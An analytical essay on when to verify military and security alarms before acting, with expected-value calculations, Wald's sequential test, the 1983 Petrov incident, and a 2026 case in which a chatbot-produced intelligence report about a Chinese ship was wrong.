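### The value of checking

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is right. Responding to a real threat after a delay *t* is worth *B*(*t*), which falls as the threat moves or the attack proceeds. Responding to a false alarm costs *C*. On average, acting at once is worth

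*p* × *B*(0) − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If people check for a time *t* first, and the check always gives the right answer, they respond only to real threats. Checking is then worth

*p* × *B*(*t*),

which is the better choice when

*p* < *C* / (*C* + *B*(0) − *B*(*t*)).

Suppose that acting on a false alarm loses 1 (*C* = 1), an immediate response to a real threat is worth 10, and a response after an hour's check is worth 5. Checking is then better than acting at once whenever *p*, the probability that an alarm is real, is below about 17%. At the invented system's precision of 4%, checking is worth 0.2 per alarm, while acting at once is worth 0.4 − 0.96 = −0.56, which is worse than ignoring the alarm.

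A higher base rate can reverse this, even if the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

| Base rate | Chance that an alarm is right | Value of acting at once | Value of checking for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | −0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 30% | 2.26 | 1.48 |
| 10% | 82% | 8.04 | 4.11 |

When attacks are five times as common as usual, acting immediately and checking for an hour first are almost equally good. In a war where one event in ten is a real threat, checking for an hour halves the value of the response, and the mistake it prevents, acting on a false alarm, has become fairly rare.

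The harm from a mistaken response matters just as much. Suppose an hour's delay always causes a loss of 5. If sending people to shelter on a false alarm causes a loss of only 0.01, they should go at once unless *p* is below 0.2%. If a mistaken strike could start a war and causes a loss of 1,000, commanders should keep checking until *p* is above 99.5%.

### When a single label decides

The estimate of *p* for the invented system's alarms as a whole is good enough to decide whether to check first. With 8 of 200 alarms correct, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%, and checking first is better throughout that range.

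Deciding whether to check first is harder for particular kinds of alarm. Before the patrols began, 4 of the 20 yearly alarms near the border post were right, and that 20% rate favours acting at once. If one of those four labels had gone missing, the estimate would have been 15%, which favours checking. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%. Patrols that prevent attacks also lower the recorded rate, so commanders may respond more slowly to the next alarm because an earlier response succeeded.

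A Bayesian estimate has the same problem. If the maintainers start from the neutral Beta(1,1) prior, 4 correct alarms out of 20 give an estimate of 23%, and they should act. If they start from Beta(1,24), which averages 4% like the system's alarms in general, the estimate is 11%, and they should check first. Both priors are defensible, so whether a patrol leaves immediately depends on which one the maintainers choose.

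That choice matters more the further *p* is from the threshold. If the true *p* is 16%, either choice gives nearly the same result. If it is 8%, acting at once loses about 0.5 more per alarm than checking. If it is 42%, checking loses about 1.5 more per alarm than acting at once.

### Checks that can be wrong

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose the check confirms a share *s* of real threats and wrongly confirms a share *w* of false alarms. Its value is then

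*p* × *s* × *B*(*t*) − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *C*.

With *s* at 90% and *w* at 10%, an hour's check in the invented system is worth 0.08 per alarm instead of 0.20, which is still better than acting at once or ignoring the alarm. Acting at once becomes better at 14% instead of 17%, because a poorer check is less worth waiting for.

Most alarms that pass such a check are still false. A real threat is nine times as likely as a false alarm to pass, so the odds that the alarm is real rise from 1:24 to 9:24, or 27%. Passing a second check of the same quality would raise that to 77%, if its errors are independent of the first check's. Two analysts who read the same faulty sensor will make the same mistake. In the NORAD alert of 1979, the raw sensor data provided an independent check.

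### Wald's rule for when to stop

An analyst doesn't have to fix the length of a check in advance. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed gathering evidence until it is strong enough to choose one action or the other. After each observation, the analyst updates the evidence ratio, which is how many times likelier everything seen so far would be if the threat were real than if it were not. The analyst

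- acts once the ratio reaches about (1 − *β*)/*α*,
- dismisses the alarm once it falls to about *β*/(1 − *α*), and
- keeps looking in between.

Here *α* is the acceptable chance of acting on a harmless event, and *β* is the acceptable chance of dismissing a real threat.

Suppose each source points to a threat in 80% of real cases and 20% of harmless ones. A source that points to a threat multiplies the ratio by 4, and one that points away divides it by 4. With *α* at 1% and *β* at 5%, the limits are 95 and about 1/20. The analyst therefore acts when supporting sources outnumber contrary ones by four, and dismisses the alarm when contrary sources outnumber supporting ones by three. On average, the analyst needs about five sources for a harmless event and six or seven for a real threat. An analyst who consulted the same number of sources for every alarm would need 14 to make as few errors.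 At two minutes per source, a false alarm takes about 10 minutes on average to dismiss instead of 28.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low or lower needs fewer observations on average. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates this result. The limits are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past them. In the example it goes from 64 to 256, so the actual error rates are about 0.4% and 1.6%, lower than the analyst asked for.

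*An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015) shows that if the ratio ends exactly on a limit, the time it took to get there gives no further information about whether the threat is real. A decision after four minutes is then as reliable as one after forty, so a commander has no reason to distrust it for being quick.

Wald's limits don't include the base rate, so the analyst has to add it. In peacetime, a likelihood ratio of 256 raises the chance that the hypothetical system's alarm is right from 4% to 91%. In the war example, 82% of alarms are right to begin with, and a single supporting source raises the chance to 95%.

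The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the analyst knows how often each kind of evidence accompanies real threats. With ten attacks a year, "80% of real cases" may mean eight attacks out of ten, and the adversary may have planted some of the evidence. An estimated multiplier of 4 could really be 2. Four supporting sources would then multiply the odds by 16 instead of 256, and the alarm would have a 40% chance of being right instead of 91%.

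### Stopping before a deadline

Wald's test also has no deadline. Whether the standard of evidence should fall as time runs out depends on how the value of a response declines. A guard ten minutes from a site where attacks last 15 minutes loses nothing by checking for five minutes, even if the alarm looks fairly convincing. After that, the guard must decide whether to go. If success is worth 10 points and a wasted trip loses 1 point, the guard should go if the probability that the alarm is real is above one in eleven.

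If the value of a response falls gradually, the threshold for responding can rise instead. In the earlier example, an immediate response is better than none when *p* is above 9%. After an hour, the response is worth half as much, so *p* has to be above 17%.

*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) solves a general version of this problem. An observer receives noisy evidence about whether a reward is good or bad and can take it only before a random deadline. The paper proves that the best rule is to act the first time the probability of a good reward reaches a boundary that changes over time, not necessarily in one direction. The model assumes that good rewards disappear no later than bad ones. The same is often true of threats, since a missile launcher drives off after firing and a farm truck may not. If half of real threats leave within an hour and harmless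 vehicles all stay, the odds that a vehicle still there is a threat fall from 1 in 24 to 1 in 48. The model also includes no penalty for watching longer, so dismissing a case before the deadline is almost never worthwhile, but in a busy warning centre every open case takes up an analyst's time.

People who decide under time pressure seem to accept weaker evidence as time passes. *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015) notes that models with falling thresholds describe behaviour well when there is a deadline or a penalty for waiting. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can take a deadline into account without lowering its standard of evidence. The method keeps a score for the evidence against an event being harmless. The score starts at 1, and each new observation multiplies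 it by a number that averages at most 1 if the event is harmless. If people act only when the score reaches 100, a harmless event has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering a response, however long they watch. The method adjusts how strongly each observation can change the score, based on the time left and the evidence so far. For the invented system's 192 false alarms, this would mean at most about two mistaken responses a year. The drawback is that some real threats will not reach 100 in time.

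### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite command centre near Moscow, correctly reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

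Petrov told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. In Wald's test, the small size of the attack was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose the alarm had a 4% chance of being right before Petrov considered the number of missiles, and a false alarm was 50 times as likely as a real first strike to show only five. The chance then falls below 0.1%. Petrov's own estimate that night was much higher, at about even odds.

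The calculation strongly favours checking in this case. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet ground radar would detect it some minutes before that. Waiting for the radar would use up time that the leaders needed, but a mistaken retaliation would have started a nuclear war. The satellite system had given its false warning the highest reliability rating, which shows that a confidence score is of little use when the cause of the error has never come up before.

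Petrov, however, reported a false alarm without waiting for the radar. If he had been wrong, the leadership would have lost several minutes before the radar showed the missiles. "Unconfirmed" would have been more accurate than "false", although it might have alarmed his superiors more. It is unclear how close the incident came to war, because Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to use nuclear weapons would have needed confirmation from several systems. This is only limited reassurance, because tensions were high that month after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner.

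### The false report about a Chinese ship

A more recent case involved a chatbot rather than a warning classifier. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format.

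Officials stopped the operation after looking at the underlying intelligence, when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying.

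The case for checking was even clearer here than in 1983. A cargo ship travels about 360 nautical miles a day at 15 knots, and aircraft can follow it, so waiting a day would have done little harm unless the ship was close to port. If a wrongful boarding does ten times as much harm as that delay, commanders should check unless they are at least 91% sure that the warning is right. The familiar format probably made them surer than they should have been, because it hid the claim's source.

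The check worked because officials went back to the original intelligence. Rereading the finished report, or asking a second chatbot to summarise it, might only have repeated the error. They also finished checking before the only irreversible step, which may have been partly luck. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no joint guidelines for catching them.

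In September, three senior senators asked for inspectors general to investigate US military AI failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter also cited public accounts of an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. According to Agahi, more than 150 people died at an elementary school there, including at least 123 children. Investigators have not publicly established what part AI played. If the accounts are right, checking the target against the same outdated data would not have caught the mistake.

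### Too much trust and too little

The value of a human check depends on how carefully the person reviews each alarm. People who trust an automated system too much approve its false alarms, which raises *w*, and people who trust it too little dismiss real threats, which lowers *s*. In the invented system, if reviewers approved half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, the value of the check would fall from 0.08 to −0.30, which is worse than ignoring every alarm. If they confirmed only half of the real threats instead of 90%, the value would fall almost to zero.

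Experiments have found that people can both over-trust automated advice and be too ready to reject it. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Some also followed wrong advice from the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it. More recently, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with and without advice. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-trust it. Those with the least knowledge were slightly inclined to reject its advice, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Neither experiment used trained warning crews, so the size of these effects in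 a real centre is uncertain.

Trained crews can make the same mistake. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both men aboard. The system had classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had held their fire. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, so the base rate should have made any crew suspicious of such an alarm.

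False alarms have the opposite effect. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that about 90% of their participants answered alarms roughly in proportion to how often the alarms were right. If the invented system's staff did that, they would answer 8 of its 200 alarms a year. If they chose those 8 at random, they would find a real threat about once every three years. But the experiment tested alarms that were right between 25% and 75% of the time, so applying its result here is a large extrapolation.

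Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But Christopher Wickens and colleagues found no such effect in a study of collision alerts in US air traffic control, nearly half of which were false. They saw no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the real ones. Controllers can check each alert against the aircraft on their screens, while a household that hears a tornado siren often can't check the warning. This suggests giving reviewers the raw evidence as well as the score, and perhaps asking for their own judgement before showing them the score.

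### Supervision, reassessment and graded responses

Some military planners expect attacks to be so fast that people will supervise machines instead of approving each action. The US Air Force predicted in a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring decisions as a system carried them out. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, also describes commanders having to act faster than traditional methods allow, but wants people to verify lethal actions.

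The calculation supports automatic action in some cases. Against an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds, the only choice is to act at once or not at all. Disconnecting an office computer by mistake does little harm, so automatic action makes sense even when most alarms are false. But the Patriot crew were supervisors too, and a minute was not enough for them to catch the error. Where a mistake would kill people, supervision protects them only if the supervisor has enough time and evidence to disagree with the warning.

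Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin took the argument much further in 2019, proposing that the United States consider an AI system with nuclear response decisions made in advance, because newer missiles leave a president too little time. The argument from speed is weakest here because submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack. A delay therefore loses only part of the value of the response, while a mistaken launch would be about as harmful as any error could be.

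Others want to protect the time for reassessment. In the RSIS commentary *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), Dennis Phua observes that AI can speed up detection much more than judgements of intent. Leaders may therefore feel pressure to respond before they understand what a warning means, even when the system is reliable and the operators are responsible. Phua cites the 1983 alarm and a 1995 case in which Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. He accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous, but doesn't explain how to tell how much time is enough. That depends on how fast *B*(*t*) falls, so an organisation should estimate this rate for each kind of attack before a crisis.

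Faster software could also give people more time. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or recognise that a faulty sensor caused the warning. If that cut a ten-minute technical check to one minute, leaders would have nine more minutes to judge intent, provided that nobody set an earlier deadline in response.

Phua's most useful proposal is that leaders grade a response before acting on an AI-assisted warning. They would ask whether others can see the response, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their later options. Alerting one's own staff easily passes all four tests. A visible deployment may not, because an opponent can mistake it for preparation to attack and respond.

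Reversible steps can be better than either choice in the original calculation. For example, the patrol could set out at once and turn back if the check dismisses the alarm. If the loss from a wasted start is 0.1 and this policy doesn't delay the patrol, it is worth 0.4 − 0.096, or about 0.30 per alarm, compared with 0.20 for checking first. It remains better as long as the loss from a wasted start is less than about 0.21. If the departure is visible and alarms the other side, the loss could easily be greater than that, and the patrol should wait for the check.

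Commanders could decide in advance how to respond at each level of confidence. In the invented system, a new alarm has a 4% chance of being right and might start the check and an inconspicuous patrol. One confirmation raises the chance to 27%, enough to put the guards at the border post on alert. A second, independent confirmation raises it to 77%, which could justify closing the road, a visible step that the commander can reverse within the hour. Nearly one alarm in four is still false at that level, so the patrol should not open fire until it has seen the attackers.
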